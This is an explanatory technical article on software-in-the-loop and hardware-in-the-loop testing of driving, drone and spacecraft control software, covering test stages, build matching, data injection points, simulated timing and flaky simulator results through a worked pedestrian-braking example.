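# Running production autonomy software inside simulation: software-in-the-loop and hardware-in-the-loop testing of learned control systems

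## What it means to test the real software in a simulated world

Developers use software-in-the-loop (SIL) and hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing to find out how a control system behaves before it controls a physical machine. They connect the software of a driverless car, a drone or a spacecraft to a computer simulation. The simulation supplies simulated sensor readings, the software responds with steering, braking or thrust commands, and the simulation calculates how those commands would affect the machine and its surroundings. In SIL testing the software runs on an ordinary computer, while in HIL testing it runs on the real onboard computer or controller.

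The *system under test* is the software or hardware whose behaviour the developer wants to judge. The *plant*, a term from control engineering, is the physical thing being controlled, such as a car or an aircraft, or the model that stands in for it. The *production build* is the exact package that ships: compiled code, network weights, configuration, maps and calibration, under one version number. Changing any of these makes a new build, and strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the build that was tested.

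Many of these systems are *learned controllers*, in which a trained neural network makes some or all of the decisions. The network's decision rule is its *policy*. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs for cars. A modular system has separate parts for recognising objects, estimating the car's position, planning a path and controlling the pedals and steering wheel. An end-to-end system replaces some or all of those parts with a learned mapping from sensor data to driving decisions or commands.

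Road mileage alone cannot show whether such a system is safe, because fatal crashes are rare. Lambertenghi and colleagues estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A software change can require new evidence, and the driving exposes other road users to the failures the developer is looking for. Developers therefore use simulation for much of their evidence. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that the United Nations framework for automated driving includes simulation among credible test methods.

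### A car, a parked van and a pedestrian

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) along a street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 20 m ahead. If the brakes, once engaged, slow the car at a steady 7.5 m/s², its stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, 225 / 15, or 15 m. That leaves 5 m, which the car covers in a third of a second. In that time, the software must detect the pedestrian and decide to brake, and the brakes must respond. If all of this together takes half a second, the car travels 7.5 m before it starts to slow and reaches the pedestrian at about 6 m/s.

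A closed-loop test of this scene repeats a short cycle:

1. The simulator computes where the car, the van and the pedestrian are.
2. It produces the sensor data that the car would receive from that position.
3. The system under test processes the data and issues a command, for example full braking.
4. The plant model computes the car's new speed and position, and the cycle starts again.

After the run ends, a rule called the *oracle* determines the *test verdict*. Here, the rule could be that the run passes if the car never touches the pedestrian.

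In *closed loop*, what the software does changes what it receives next. If it brakes early, the pedestrian appears further away in the next images than they otherwise would. In *open loop*, its outputs don't affect what follows. A developer who plays back a recording of the same street can check whether the network detects the pedestrian in each frame, but the recorded car moves as it did that day whatever the software commands, so a late or hesitant command has no consequences. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that open-loop and closed-loop evaluations can identify different inputs as causes of failure.

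Even when the software runs on the real computer, engineers have to connect a simulator and watch how the autonomy's decisions evolve over time to judge its behaviour. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) points out that traditional processor testing may only confirm that the software runs given an input, and measure timing, throughput and computing resource use.

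### From model to vehicle

Engineers usually arrange in-the-loop tests in a sequence, and at each stage something physical or final takes the place of something simulated or provisional.

In *model-in-the-loop* (MIL) testing, the control logic, the car and the street are all models, and no production software is used. The control logic is often a block diagram in a design tool. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (2025) describes how engineers run the model in floating-point arithmetic and keep the results as reference values for the later stages.

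In *software-in-the-loop* testing, executable code replaces the model of the software. In the same paper's workflow, a tool generates this code from the model, and the code uses fixed-point arithmetic, as it will on the target processor. Fixed-point numbers keep a set number of digits after the point. They suit small processors but can round badly or overflow. Comparing the results with the model's reference values can expose these errors. This workflow fits controllers that engineers first draw as diagrams, but a large learned driving system often has no complete model that precedes the code, so its developers start with the software itself. Everything outside the software, including the street, pedestrian, camera and brakes, is still simulated.

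*Processor-in-the-loop* (PIL) testing runs the code on the onboard processor or a similar one. The world stays simulated and, according to MathWorks' *What Is Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL)?*, the simulation does not run in real time. It can therefore pause while the processor finishes its work. This stage can reveal code generation errors, excessive execution times and chip-specific behaviour.

In *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, the developer connects the physical controller to the simulator, sometimes along with other parts such as a steering actuator. In a car, the controller is usually an electronic control unit (ECU). *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies a learned controller to engine-control work, defines this stage as combining a physical ECU, selected hardware components and a plant model. The simulator must now run in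 real time because the hardware does. RoboticLab's *Test Methods*, an open textbook chapter, explains that the extra work is needed because a planner that works in software may still fail when it encounters real actuation paths, irregular timing or communication over the vehicle's data bus.

The test rig in *FaultGene* (2026) runs CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a workstation with one graphics card. An Ethernet cable connects the workstation to an NVIDIA Jetson, a small embedded computer that runs the driving software. The Jetson processes six low-resolution camera streams, or three sharper ones, at 10 frames per second and produces control commands 100 times per second. At 15 m/s, the car in the pedestrian example travels 1.5 m between camera frames. If the software needs three frames to confirm a detection, the car can use up 4.5 m of the 5 m available in that time.

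*Vehicle-in-the-loop* (ViL) testing connects a complete physical vehicle to the simulation. For example, the vehicle uses its real brakes to stop for a simulated pedestrian.

In *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, nearly all the participants described testing that progresses from models to software, then hardware, then vehicles. The early stages let them run many tests and isolate faults more easily, and the later ones add hardware interactions and physical operating conditions. Most testing happens in the early stages because there are so many possible tests. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, cite a calculation of 10³¹ possible test cases for one example set of driving scenarios. A method for reducing that number still left 120 million. Steimle and colleagues warn that such figures rest on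 many assumptions, but no test track could handle even a small fraction of 120 million tests.

### Why the labels are not enough

The names of the stages suggest a precision that they do not have. Lambertenghi and colleagues state outright that the labels do not fix which components are real, and they divide a test set-up into six components instead. In the pedestrian example these are:

- *scenario*: the street, the kerb, the weather and the light
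- *actors*: the van and the pedestrian
- *perception*: the sensors and the observations that reach the driving software
- *localization*: the estimate of the car's own position and state
- *actuation*: steering, brakes and throttle, and the motion that results
- *ECU/control*: the driving software and the computer that runs it

The table shows a typical arrangement for the pedestrian scene at each stage, though individual rigs differ. It does not list planning and decision-making separately because they are part of the system under test.

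| Stage | Scenario | Actors | Perception | Localization | Actuation | ECU/control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIL | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | model of the software |
| SIL | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | real software, ordinary computer |
| PIL | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | real software, real or similar processor |
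| HIL | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated | simulated or partly real | real |
| ViL on a test bench | simulated | simulated | real or simulated | simulated | real, with simulated road | real |
| ViL on a test track | real | simulated | real or simulated | real | real | real |

Sources are especially inconsistent about where processor-in-the-loop (PIL) testing ends and hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) testing begins. *FaultGene* calls its Jetson rig HIL. In the spacecraft framework, a test is HIL only if the processor also drives a physical reaction wheel, the spinning wheel that turns a spacecraft. A test with a flight processor connected only to a simulator is PIL, and by that definition so is the Jetson rig. MathWorks distinguishes the two by whether the simulation runs in real time, so the same equipment could be used for either.

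"Vehicle-in-the-loop" refers to an even wider range of set-ups. *From Code to Road* (2026) separates tests in which the car drives on a physical road from tests in which it stands on a laboratory bench. *A Vehicle-in-the-Loop Simulator with AI-Powered Digital Twins for Testing Automated Driving Controllers* (2025) uses the same term for a set-up whose physical vehicle is a one-tenth-scale model car. The model has real motors and real delays, but they differ from those of the car that will meet the pedestrian. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that physical execution at reduced scale does not by itself establish that results transfer to full-size vehicles. Full-size platforms in their review also differ from one another. Sim-on-Wheels keeps the vehicle's real sensors and adds virtual road users, while AD-VILS feeds the car simulated perception inputs. Of these two, only Sim-on-Wheels would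 include the camera that has to detect the pedestrian.

Such variety is common: across 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues found 37 combinations of real and simulated content that occurred only once each.

Even labeling each component as real or simulated can be too coarse. Steimle and colleagues add a category between the two, *emulated*, for a physical stand-in that behaves like the real thing for the purpose at hand. A car-shaped balloon, for example, occupies space on the track as a car does, but may produce different sensor data. By this standard, an ordinary test drive may not be entirely real. In one of their examples, the target control unit, with its target software, is installed in a predecessor of the intended vehicle and uses pre-production sensors.

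Steimle and colleagues also describe a single HIL bench that offers two models of how the car moves. Only the double-track model can represent a car braking with its left wheels on dry asphalt and its right wheels in a wet gutter, because the single-track model merges the left and right wheels on each axle into one. If the gutter beside the parked van is wet, the same build on the same HIL bench could stop in time with one model and hit the pedestrian with the other. They therefore argue that developers should choose a specific *test bench configuration* for each test case, with every element named, instead of choosing a method such as HIL. Their scheme still depends on expert judgement, because some kinds of model, including sensor models, lack accepted measures of validity.

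### The Shuttle laboratory and the case for the shipped code

The practice is much older than driverless cars. A well-documented early example is NASA's Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory (SAIL) in Houston, where engineers assembled the Space Shuttle's electronics on the ground and ran them as if in flight. *Shuttle Avionics Integration Laboratory* (Chambers, 1977) describes the approach, which was to use flight hardware wherever feasible and otherwise build simulators that gave the rest of the hardware the same electrical connections and signals it would have in the vehicle.

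Greg Blackburn, who joined the shuttle avionics laboratory in 1980, described its test rig to NASA's *Facilities Oral History Project* (2009). The rig used real computers, cables and flight software, and simulated the wings, engines and external fuel tank. He summed up the philosophy as "test what you fly and fly what you test". The rig had its own orbiter number, OV-095. According to NASA's *Avionics Systems Laboratory/Building 16 Historical Documentation* (2010), it played a key role in certifying hardware and software for the first flight of each orbiter. *Houston's Hidden Space Shuttle Opening to Public Tours* reports that engineers also developed and tested the flight software there for each of the 135 missions.

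Blackburn also recalled that when a test went wrong, the engineers had to work out whether the fault was in the new software or in the laboratory itself, and they could go back and forth several times before they knew. Every later version of the method has the same difficulty.

SAIL's engineers could have tested a model of the flight software much more cheaply, but a model reflects the designers' intent, which may differ from the software the programmers delivered. Suppose the design for the car calls for two consecutive camera frames to confirm a pedestrian, but the configuration file in the production build says five. At 10 frames per second, two frames take at most 0.2 seconds, and the car can still stop if the rest of the chain is quick. Five frames can take half a second, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 6 m/s. A model with the intended value passes the test every time, so only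 running the production build with its shipped configuration file can expose the fault.

The case for testing the real software is even stronger when the controller is learned. An engineer can model a hand-written braking rule by reading it and copying its logic in simplified form, but a neural network has no such rule because its behaviour lies in its trained weights. A simpler substitute might agree with the network on most images and differ on the few that matter, such as an image of a pedestrian half hidden by a van.

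## Running the shipped build on a different computer

A SIL test runs the software on an ordinary computer, which has no cameras or brakes and often has a different type of processor from the vehicle's. Engineers therefore usually have to alter or replace parts of the build before it will run. The test result applies to the altered version, and how far it also holds for the shipped build depends on what the engineers changed.

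### A SIL test in PX4

PX4 is open-source flight-control software for drones. PX4's *Simulation* describes how a single command builds the flight code for a desktop computer, starts it, launches a simulator and connects the two. With most simulators, the programs then exchange messages in a loop:

1. The simulator sends readings from a simulated GPS receiver and simulated motion sensors.
2. A module that PX4 uses only in simulation writes these readings to PX4's internal message channels, where the sensor drivers would write them in flight.
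3. The flight code estimates the drone's position and attitude and calculates motor commands.
4. PX4 blocks any real motors and sends the commands to the simulator, which applies them to the simulated drone.

The simulator can also send the drone's true position and attitude, so developers can compare them with PX4's estimates. The estimation and control code runs as it would in flight, but the drivers for the physical sensor chips do not run, so the test cannot reveal faults in them. The code that receives the simulator's messages also differs between PX4's SIL and HIL modes.

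### What belongs to the build

The compiled code in a production build includes drivers and *middleware*, the software that carries messages between programs. A change in any one part of the build can alter the result of the pedestrian test.

| Part | What it does | A change that could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Program | detects, plans and controls | A new compiler version rounds a distance differently, and a borderline decision changes. |
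| Network weights | determine what the network detects | After retraining, the network misses a pedestrian half hidden by a van. |
| Configuration | sets thresholds and options | The software waits for five frames instead of two before it confirms a pedestrian. |
| Map | describes lanes and speed limits | An outdated map gives a higher speed limit, and the car arrives too fast. |
| Calibration | records where each sensor sits and points | The recorded camera angle is wrong by one degree. |
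| Middleware | carries messages between programs | Camera images arrive late or not at all. |
| Drivers | read the sensors and operate the actuators | A driver stamps each image 50 ms late, and the car misplaces the pedestrian by 0.75 m. |

The small calibration error has a large effect on the distance estimate. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above a flat road and the software calculates a pedestrian's distance from the angle to their feet. At 20 m, that angle is about 4.3 degrees below the horizontal. If the software measures it as 3.3 degrees, it places the pedestrian 26 m away.

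*EDGAR* (Karle, Betz and colleagues, 2023) describes a research car at the Technical University of Munich and a detailed virtual copy of it. The copy includes a published file giving the position and orientation of every sensor, which helps developers put the simulated cameras where the real ones are. Two cars of the same model can differ slightly, so a test record should name the car whose calibration the test used.

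Middleware can also affect timing, because cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) produce a lot of data. *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, which found that Apollo transmits large amounts of data with less delay because its programs share memory. Replacing the middleware for a desktop test could therefore change when each image reaches the detector.

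### Four ways to run it off the vehicle

The most common approach for small autopilots is to recompile the source code for a desktop processor. ArduPilot's *SITL Simulator (Software in the Loop)* describes how developers do this for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, using an ordinary C++ compiler. They can then examine the running code with desktop debuggers and analysis tools. The source code stays largely the same, but the compiled instructions differ, and the size of some numbers can change. For example, if a program counts microseconds since start-up in the C++ type "unsigned long", the count returns to zero after about 72 minutes on a 32-bit flight controller, but only after more than 500,000 years on a 64-bit Linux desktop. A fault triggered by the reset could bring down a drone on a long flight and would never appear in the SIL test.

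ArduPilot's developers can also do the reverse and run the simulation on the vehicle. In *Simulation on Hardware*, the autopilot's own processor runs both the flight software and the simulation, and developers can check that the real control surfaces move correctly during a simulated mission. The test uses the real processor, but running the simulation adds work that the processor would not have in flight.

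A second approach is to run the same *container*, a package that holds a program with the libraries and settings it needs. If the vehicle and the test server have compatible processors, the compiled files can be byte-for-byte identical. The container still uses the host's operating-system kernel, device drivers and graphics processor, so timing and the neural network's calculations can differ.

Many onboard computers have Arm processors, while most desktops have x86 processors, which use a different instruction set. EDGAR carries a computer of each type. For such a car, developers have to build the container once for each processor, and they can publish both versions under the same name and version tag. Two engineers who download that tag may therefore run different compiled code. A container may also hold a different build from the one that runs on the vehicle. For example, PX4's *仿真* ("Simulation"),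 from a newer edition of the PX4 documentation, offers ready-made containers for SIL testing. Developers who use them don't have to compile PX4, but the containers hold the desktop build instead of the flight firmware.

An *emulator* lets engineers run the compiled program exactly as it ships on a computer with a different processor. It translates each instruction for the onboard processor into instructions that the host computer can carry out, so any errors the compiler introduced are still present. The emulator does not preserve timing, and it can only stand in for devices that someone has modelled, which may not include the chip that runs the neural network.

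Emulation is also slow. Braun and Williams write in *Agile Development Of Software-Defined Vehicles Using Cloud-Based Virtual Prototypes* that traditional instruction-set simulators run at roughly a hundredth of the speed of the eventual hardware, so a ten-second pedestrian scene would take about 17 minutes. That speed figure comes from Synopsys's promotion of a tool it sells. Braun and Williams propose running Arm software on Arm servers without translation, but an Arm server still has a different chip from the one in the car.

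The program may not start if a device is missing. A driving program, for example, might try to read the camera's serial number and stop if it gets no reply. Engineers then re-host the software with *stand-ins*, small programs that send the replies the missing devices would send. The planning and control code can stay unchanged. But a stand-in usually replies at once and without error, while a real camera may restart, drop images or report a fault, so the code that handles those events goes untested. Teams often combine stand-ins with one of the other approaches, as PX4 does when it recompiles the flight code and bypasses the sensor drivers.

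### Where the simulated data enter

Engineers also have to choose the *injection point*, the place in the processing chain where simulated data replace real data. A later injection point leaves more of the software untested.

| Injection point | What the simulator supplies for the pedestrian scene | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | camera images of a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van | lens, image sensor, camera driver |
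| Detected objects | a list entry: pedestrian, 20 m ahead, walking at 1.5 m/s | all of the above, plus the detection network and the rule for confirming detections |
| Planner inputs | the pedestrian's predicted path and the car's own position | all of the above, plus tracking, prediction and localization |

With the configuration fault, the software waits for five frames (half a second) instead of two. If planning and braking together add 0.1 seconds, the faulty build takes 0.6 seconds to start braking when the simulator supplies images, and the car hits the pedestrian at almost 8 m/s. When the simulator supplies a list of confirmed objects, the software never uses the faulty setting, so the planner receives the pedestrian's data at once and the car stops 3.5 m short.

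Injecting data later in the pipeline makes tests faster, because the simulator does not have to render images, and makes the cause of a failure easier to find. If the planner receives perfect inputs and the car still hits a pedestrian, the fault lies in planning, control or the simulation. TUM lists basic two-dimensional tests under SIL and evaluation of the full software in 3D under HIL.

The choice of simulator partly determines the injection point, where simulated data enters the autonomy software. Cheng and colleagues cite interfaces that connect Autoware to CARLA and to CommonRoad, a collection of motion-planning problems. CARLA can render camera images, so developers can use it to test detection. CommonRoad describes other road users by their positions and shapes, so it is suited to testing the planner.

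openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company comma, lets developers choose the injection point themselves when they replay a recorded drive. With the tool in *Replay driving data*, a developer lists which types of recorded message to send and which to block. If she blocks the recorded planner output, for example, she can run a new planner on the remaining messages, though only in open loop.

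comma also uses recorded drives to check for unintended changes in the code. *Process replay* describes a test that feeds a recording to openpilot's programs one at a time and compares each output with a stored reference. But a copy of the test script in Qodo's *Validating Process Replay Testing in OpenPilot*, which uses recordings from 2024, excludes the two programs that run neural networks. The programs that depend on the driving network receive its recorded output instead. A new set of weights could miss every pedestrian and the test would still pass. A separate openpilot test, which Qodo also reproduces, does run the driving network's program, but on blank images. It can show whether the program handles incoming frames correctly, though not whether the network detects anyone.

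### A racing car in a Functional Mock-up Unit

In a closed-loop test, the software also needs a plant to control, and engineers often build the plant model in a different tool from the rest of the simulation. The *Functional Mock-up Interface* (FMI) is a standard for packaging models so that other programs can run them. Each package, called a *Functional Mock-up Unit* (FMU), is a compressed file containing the model as compiled code, C source code or both, along with a description of its inputs, outputs and parameters.

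FMI also defines the functions that another program calls to run the model. For the pedestrian scene, the simulator would set the brake command, tell the FMU to advance by 10 ms, and read the car's new speed and position. In FMI's *co-simulation* form, the FMU contains its own solver, the numerical method that calculates how the model changes over time. In the *model exchange* form, the FMU supplies the equations and the importing program solves them. The standard covers only the connection, so an FMU with a badly wrong tyre model can still comply fully.

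Lambertini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting*, connect a university team's racing software to a detailed vehicle model in an FMU. They wanted to start tests in the middle of the track at high speed, which never happens in a real race, and they had to alter several modules to do it:

- The localization module needs about a second of sensor data before it can estimate the car's position. For the first three seconds, an added program supplies the true position from the simulator, and after that it forwards the module's own estimates.
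- The safety module would normally stop the car until every other module is ready. In these tests it ignores all errors for the first three seconds.
- The mission module normally expects the car to start in the pit lane, so the team added a setting that skips the usual start-up sequence.
- The controller starts in the gear that matches the simulated car.

Lambertini and colleagues consider the software equivalent to the real car's after this start-up period. That is reasonable for the planning and control logic, but the added program still handles every position message. In one test, the car starts at 270 km/h, so it covers 225 m in the first three seconds, before the safety module responds to any error.

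The simulation runs whenever a team member proposes a change to the code. An automated system compiles the new version, copies its configuration files, replaces some settings for the chosen scenario and starts the run. The test fails if, for example, the car leaves the track or strays too far from its planned path. These checks use the car's true position from the FMU, because the software's own estimate might be wrong. The car can pass through its simulated opponents, and a script checks the logs for collisions afterwards.

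On a workstation, the team can run these tests at three times real-time speed. Replacing the localization module with the true position raises this to four times, but the tests then no longer cover localization. Lambertini and colleagues found no significant differences in results such as lap time between the faster runs and real-time runs.

The team also uses the set-up to inject faults. In one scenario, the software loses all GPS and optical sensor data as it begins to overtake a slower car. The test also delays the motion sensor data and a lidar-based position estimate by 100 ms. The car completes the manoeuvre and stops safely. When the team increases the delay in the lidar-based estimate to 500 ms, the car crashes into its opponent and leaves the track.

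The simulator does not produce lidar or camera data. Lambertini and colleagues say they need to add lidar data to simulate the lidar-based algorithm properly. The overtaking tests are therefore better evidence of how the rest of the software handles a late estimate than of when that algorithm would fail. The team has also not yet reproduced the car's low-level data connections, so the sensor drivers remain untested.

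### Matching the tested build to the shipped one

Before a team claims that its simulation results apply to the shipped build, it has to show that the files match. It can do this with a *hash*, a short string calculated from a file's contents that will almost certainly change if even one bit of the file does. The team compares the hashes of the program, weights, configuration, map and calibration on both computers. If the engineers recompiled the program for a desktop, its hash will differ, and they have to record the source version and compiler settings instead. The version name alone may not identify the compiled code. For example, *openpilot* lists separate prebuilt releases for two of comma's devices, so a test record should state which release the team used.

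Two computers with identical files can still run the software with different settings. PX4 developers can override any parameter when they start a simulation, for example to replace the usual position estimator with a simpler one. This leaves the configuration file and its hash unchanged, so the team also needs to record the settings from the running software. For test drives, Cheng and colleagues propose storing each run with the state of the vehicle and software, a snapshot of the configuration, the scenario and the recorded data, so that other engineers can later trace a result to the conditions that produced it.

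The next step is a *back-to-back* test, in which engineers give two versions the same inputs and compare the outputs. MathWorks recommends this for checking generated ArduPilot code against its model, and a team can use the same method to compare a desktop with the onboard computer. The test works best in open loop with recorded data, because in closed loop a tiny difference in one command can make the two runs diverge. comma has some of the equipment for this, since it keeps ten of its devices in a closet, where they continuously replay recorded drives. According to *Safety*, comma also runs SIL, HIL and in-vehicle tests before each release.

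The team also has to decide how closely the outputs must agree. Some operations can be held to an exact match. For example, one openpilot test, which Qodo reproduces, compares a hash of processed camera images with a stored one. Neural network outputs usually need a tolerance because different chips round numbers differently. Modular's *logit comparison*, a guide to checking language models, advises developers to compare a network's raw output scores against a threshold instead of expecting them to be identical. openpilot's process replay also allows small numerical differences, and developers can set it to ignore certain fields, though that could hide real changes in them.

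Even a small difference in detection score, within the accepted tolerance, can delay braking enough to cause a collision. Suppose the team accepts differences of up to 0.05, and the software counts a frame towards confirming a pedestrian only if the score is at least 0.5. If the desktop gives the first frame 0.51 and the onboard computer gives it 0.49, the back-to-back test passes, but the onboard computer needs one more frame to confirm the pedestrian. With the correct two-frame setting, the car in the desktop test stops half a metre short of the pedestrian. The real car travels another 1.5 m before it brakes and hits the pedestrian at about 4 m/s. The team should therefore also require both computers to command braking on the same frame.

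## Simulated time and repeatable runs

Two runs of the pedestrian test can end differently even when the build, the settings and the computer are the same. The car may stop half a metre short in one run and hit the pedestrian in the next. Engineers call a test *flaky* if it passes in some runs and fails in others with no change to the software or the test. A *deterministic* simulation always produces the same result from the same starting state and actions. Many driving simulators are not deterministic, and the driving software can add further variation.

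### Why identical runs diverge

Driving software consists of many threads, sequences of instructions that can run at the same time, and the operating system decides when each one gets a processor core. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reviews how this affects game engines, the video-game software beneath simulators such as CARLA. When threads have equal priority, the operating system may run them in a different order each time, which can also change the order in which messages between programs arrive. If the planner starts just before a new position message arrives, it uses the old one. With one message every 100 ms, a car travelling at 15 m/s may be 1.5 m further along than the planner assumes.

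A busy computer can also lose data. Many programs keep only the latest few messages, so they may discard an image before a busy detector can process it. In the pedestrian test, one lost image delays the confirmation by at least 100 ms.

The *physics step* is the amount of time the simulator advances the car's motion in each calculation. A simple method calculates the distance travelled in each step by multiplying the car's speed at the start of the step by the step's length. A braking car slows down during the step, so the method overestimates the distance. Over a full stop from 15 m/s, the error is 15 × step / 2. A step of 0.05 s adds 0.375 m to the stopping distance, and a step of 0.1 s adds 0.75 m. The car that should stop 0.5 m short therefore stops 0.125 m short with the shorter step and hits the pedestrian with the longer one.

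Games often use a variable step equal to the time the previous frame took, so the stopping distance can depend on how busy the computer is. A fixed step removes this variation but not the error, so with a step of 0.1 s the car hits the pedestrian in every run.

Some variation between runs is deliberate. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) gives the examples of a simulated lidar that occasionally drops weak reflections and background drivers who choose their actions at random. Engineers can repeat such a run by fixing the *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random sequence. The driving software may also need a fixed seed. *Model-based Development for Autonomous Driving Software Considering Parallelization* (Obi, Onozawa and colleagues, 2025) describes an Autoware component that randomly thins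 each lidar scan to a set number of points, which makes the running time of later stages easier to predict.

Arithmetic results can also differ between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues argue that rounding alone does not make runs differ, because the same operations in the same order always round the same way. But a graphics processor splits long sums among many cores, and the partial results may be combined in a different order each time. A borderline detection score could then reach the threshold in only some runs.

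### Lockstep

Engineers can remove much of this variation by running the simulator and the software in *lockstep*:

1. The simulator advances its clock and its physics by one fixed step, for example 50 ms.
2. It publishes the new sensor data, stamped with the simulated time.
3. It waits until the software has processed the data and replied with a command.
4. It applies the command and starts the next step.

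CARLA does this in its synchronous mode. The autonomy software must also take the time from the simulator instead of the computer's clock. According to Osikowicz and colleagues, a slow machine might need ten seconds to simulate one second of driving, and a fast one only two. If the software stops waiting for data from a sensor after one second of real time, only 0.1 simulated seconds will have passed on the slow machine, compared with 0.5 on the fast one.

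Lockstep controls the exchange between the simulator and the software, but not necessarily the order of events inside the software. If the simulator waits only for the final command, the planner may send it before the detector has finished processing the latest image. To prevent this, the simulator has to wait for every program whose output matters.

In lockstep, simulated time stops while the simulator waits for the software, so computing adds no delay. If the detector needs 100 ms per image on the onboard computer, the real car travels another 0.1 s × 15 m/s = 1.5 m before braking starts. This delay is the same as waiting for one more camera frame, and it is long enough for the car to hit the pedestrian.

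Lockstep also prevents queues. Suppose the detector needs 150 ms per image and the camera takes one every 100 ms. If the software processes every image, each one waits 50 ms longer than the one before. The result for the first image takes 150 ms, but the result for an image taken one second later takes 650 ms, during which the car travels almost 10 m. In a lockstep test, the next image does not arrive until the software has replied, so no queue forms and the software never misses a deadline.

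### Real-time clocks and measured delays

The alternative is to let the simulation run freely in real time. *Simulation-based Validation of Smart Grids* (2017) defines *real-time simulation* of power networks as simulation in which each fixed step takes exactly as much wall-clock time as it simulates. The simulator must therefore finish its calculations for a 10 ms step within 10 ms. *Vessim* (2023), which describes a test bed for energy systems, recommends using more powerful machines, or several machines, for parts of the simulation that might take too long.

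In a free-running test, the simulated world keeps moving while the software computes, so late commands affect the result. But the delays come from the test computer. A desktop graphics processor might need only 20 ms per image, which would hide most of the problem. A simulator that falls behind can also make properly working software look faulty by delivering images late.

A team can instead measure the delays on the onboard computer and replay them in simulated time. The simulator still waits for each command, but applies it only after the measured delay. With a 100 ms delay and a 10 ms step, the command takes effect ten steps later. Replaying the same delays gives the same timing in every run. However, the delays may not suit a new scene, because a crowded street can give the tracker and planner more work than the street where the team measured them.

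The team can avoid that problem by including the onboard computer in the loop without requiring the simulator to run in real time. The simulator sends an image and pauses. The computer processes the image at its normal speed and returns a command and the time it took. The simulator then advances simulated time by that amount before applying the command. It also has to generate any images the camera would have taken in the meantime, or the queue will be missing again. This way, the simulator can spend a minute rendering a detailed image without making the software appear late.

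*Virtual Communication Stack* (2020) describes a related technique for simulating emergency radio networks with real equipment. If the simulator takes 3 ms to compute an event that is due after 10 ms, a controller holds the event until it is due, then passes it to the hardware. If the simulation falls behind, the hardware has to wait, and some onboard computers restart when messages stop arriving. Pauses also let the processor cool and catch up on other work, so it may run faster than it would on a long drive. Engineers therefore still need to check that the software meets its deadlines on the real hardware under continuous load.

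For the pedestrian scene, with a detector that takes 20 ms on the desktop and 100 ms on the onboard computer, the results would be:

| Timing method | Extra distance before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | none | stops 0.5 m short |
| Free-running on the desktop | 0.3 m | stops 0.2 m short |
| Replay of measured onboard delays | 1.5 m | hits the pedestrian at about 4 m/s |
| Onboard computer with a pausing simulator | 1.5 m | hits the pedestrian at about 4 m/s |

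### How much results vary in practice

Chance and colleagues measured the variation in CARLA itself, without any driving software. They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes at a T-junction and repeated each of six scenes 1,000 times, in synchronous mode with a 0.05 s step. At each moment, they calculated the standard deviation of every car's and pedestrian's position across the runs, and accepted a value of up to 1 cm. They also ran other programs to load the computer.

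Scenes with only pedestrians repeated almost perfectly. In scenes with cars but no collision, the largest deviation was 7 cm. When a car hit a pedestrian, the largest deviation rose to 59 cm, and a second car that had not been involved began to deviate about five seconds later. All deviations stayed below 1 cm when the team ignored everything after a collision and kept the computer's load at 75% or less. Chance and colleagues therefore suggest ending a test at the first collision. This is enough to check whether the car touches the pedestrian, but studying what the car does after an impact requires a more repeatable simulator.

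The variation matters more once driving software reacts to it. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested five combinations of simulator and driving system. They generated 1,000 random tests for each, or 100 for the slowest, and ran every test ten times. They used synchronous mode and fixed the seeds and traffic-light timings wherever the simulator allowed it. The table gives the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

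| Set-up | Staying in lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from fixed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 67% | 74% | 33% |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | 1% | not tested | not tested |

Amini and colleagues suggest that Transfuser, the end-to-end system, is flakier than the modular Pylot because its single network passes small image differences straight into its commands, while Pylot's conventional controller can correct some of them. The lane-keeping results fit that explanation, but Transfuser's verdicts on distance from other vehicles changed slightly less often than Pylot's.

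Running each test only once hid many failures. With Pylot, single runs found 19 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, and taking the worst of ten runs of each test found 66. For CARLA's autopilot, the same count rose from 0 to 645. That rise is hard to reconcile with the 7% in the table, because rerunning a test can add a failure only if its verdict changes between runs.

The simulator may have caused some of the extra failures. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one that broke the laws of physics, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. They argue that engineers should investigate the rest instead of discarding them. In eight of the 40, however, the car suddenly began to spin, and an engineer would need to find out whether the driving software or the simulator caused the spin before reporting a defect.

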